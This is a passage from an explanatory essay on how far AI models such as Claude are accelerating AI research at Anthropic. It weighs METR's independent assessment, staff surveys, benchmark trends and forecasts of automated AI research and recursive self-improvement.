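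8^s

With an eightfold rise in lines of code, a researcher's productivity grows by a factor of 1.5 if coding takes a fifth of their time, 2 if it takes a third and 2.8 if it takes half. If each line is worth only half as much as before, the effective rise in code is fourfold, and the productivity of a researcher who spends a third of their time coding grows by a factor of 1.6.

Research speeds up less than individual researchers do, because experiments also need compute. If compute and labour count equally in the same formula and compute stays fixed, doubling every researcher's output makes research √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with a modest rise in research speed.

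### How often AI completes a task

Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the rate also depends on which tasks people choose to hand over.

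In a second test, which is the same for every model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not show how much faster real training would become. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which shows how much less there is to gain from code that experts have already tuned.

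Anthropic also tested whether Claude can decide what to try next. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge, again a Claude model, preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and that of Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If p is the share of decisions that a researcher gets wrong, Mythos Preview would come out ahead in roughly

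0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all decisions. For this to reach one half, the researcher would have to get about two thirds of them wrong.

Agents can do much better when they have a score to improve. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score, and both papers those agents wrote were clear rejections.

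OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Even if the agents completed 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

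The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real research tasks its agents can do reliably has stayed flat. But Anthropic cites METR's tests, in which the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every four months. It says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, so the required success rate probably does not explain the difference. A likelier reason is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which real research often lacks.

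### How much faster staff think they work

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff now use, but the trial shows that people's own estimates can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey cited there was weak evidence about risk because of its size, wording and coarse questions.

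The gain in value from using AI can also be smaller than the gain in speed. For example, if AI makes a low-priority chart ten times quicker to draw, people draw more low-priority charts. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

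The latest estimates from Anthropic are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used its most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, so they can't be compared directly with the March median.

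### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and measures of training efficiency, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

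METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most staff on the project believe Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

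The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the results of the released models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so outside researchers have had no chance to test them.

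METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and there are signs that work done entirely by AI will soon matter more.

METR also says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high by comparison. If a more typical rate for those years was 25% higher than Anthropic's, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much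 more useful new models were in practice.

METR looked for limits that might stop progress within the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, compute or data. It changed its view of the limits several times as it received more detailed information, which weakens the finding as support for expecting a fast takeoff. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much"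 AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The staff's estimates and METR's factor of two are hard to reconcile unless something other than labour limits progress or the staff exaggerate. If AI really multiplied their work by 12 and this alone doubled the pace, progress would rise only as labour to the power

ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28

Doubling the pace once more would then require another twelvefold gain.

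### Why METR's figure and Anthropic's differ

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below twofold and more likely too high than too low, but the company found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

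METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

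In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanied the model's release, found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Mowshowitz gives its estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times. METR's headline figure, published six weeks later, seems to contradict the system card, but the two answer different questions:

| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
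|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | To mid-2026 | Speed-up of research due to AI | Significant, but below 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | To September 2026 | Whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace | No |
| METR, benchmark trend | October 2025 to October 2026, against earlier years | Growth in scores from all causes | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress on well-specified tasks from all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

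Comparing the benchmark trend with the system card requires separating AI's contribution from other factors. If the old pace is 1, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If it accounts for only 51%, AI alone raised the pace to 1.46. Both figures are below two, consistent with the system card's finding.

However, the uncertainty is large enough that the factor could be above two. At 80%, the ends of METR's interval give factors of 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's staff also had some help from AI before October 2025, so a comparison with research done without any AI would give a higher factor than a comparison with the pace before that date. The evidence supports a substantial speed-up from AI, but it is not enough to determine whether the factor has passed two.

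### Improvement by a company, not by a network

None of these figures describes a network that improves itself without new training. When Claude writes training code or runs an experiment, its own weights stay the same. Anthropic then uses the results to train another model by gradient descent, which takes large amounts of data and many chips. The system that improves is the whole company, including its staff, computers and data.

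This loop can still be recursive in the broad sense, because each model may help more in building the next one than its predecessor did. The staff's rising estimates and the improvement from 3 to 52 times in rewriting training code both suggest this, although neither is a controlled test of recursion.

METR found that training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. Anthropic's doubled pace is therefore not evidence that AI could sustain an acceleration with its chips and human labour held constant. It is therefore also weak evidence about chains of weight edits, which would have to work without these large additional inputs.

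A company loop can also run into delays that a single network would not face. Anthropic found that people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so it started using Claude as a reviewer as well. It estimated that automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. By that estimate, automatic review would have missed the rest, which makes replacing human reviewers harder than adding an automatic one.

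### What researchers expect

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark think progress is unlikely to stall. They expect efficiency gains to compound while people still choose the research directions, and they think full recursive self-improvement could plausibly follow. They answer the objection that choosing the right problem matters most by arguing that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart and that most progress in between is incremental.

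Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply, because most of the gains they could explain came from two changes, one of them the Transformer. An AI that excels at incremental work might speed up progress between such breakthroughs without bringing the next one much closer. It might also find one by running many more experiments, but that is less likely for now because the agents tend to drop good ideas after weak tests.

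Mowshowitz writes that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers and who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude "leads". Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

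In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are ratings made by the company's own models. Any forecast based on them depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If the odds instead keep multiplying by the same factor as between February and August, when they rose from about 1:99 to 26:74, the share will reach 92% in February 2027. The last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

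In August and September 2025, before these figures appeared, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI to move gradually from assisting researchers to developing AI on its own, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the unreleased systems but may also have joined the companies because they already expected rapid progress. Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, as Anthropic has since done with the models that METR examined.

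In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI progress, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

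Extrapolating from METR's measurements gives a similar date. In spring 2026, METR found that Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. A six-month project takes a person roughly 1,000 working hours, which is about six doublings longer. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 if task length doubles every four months, or in late 2029 if it doubles every seven months, as it did before the recent acceleration. Both dates assume that success on well-specified tasks carries over to real research, where Naam found no growth in reliable task length to extrapolate from.
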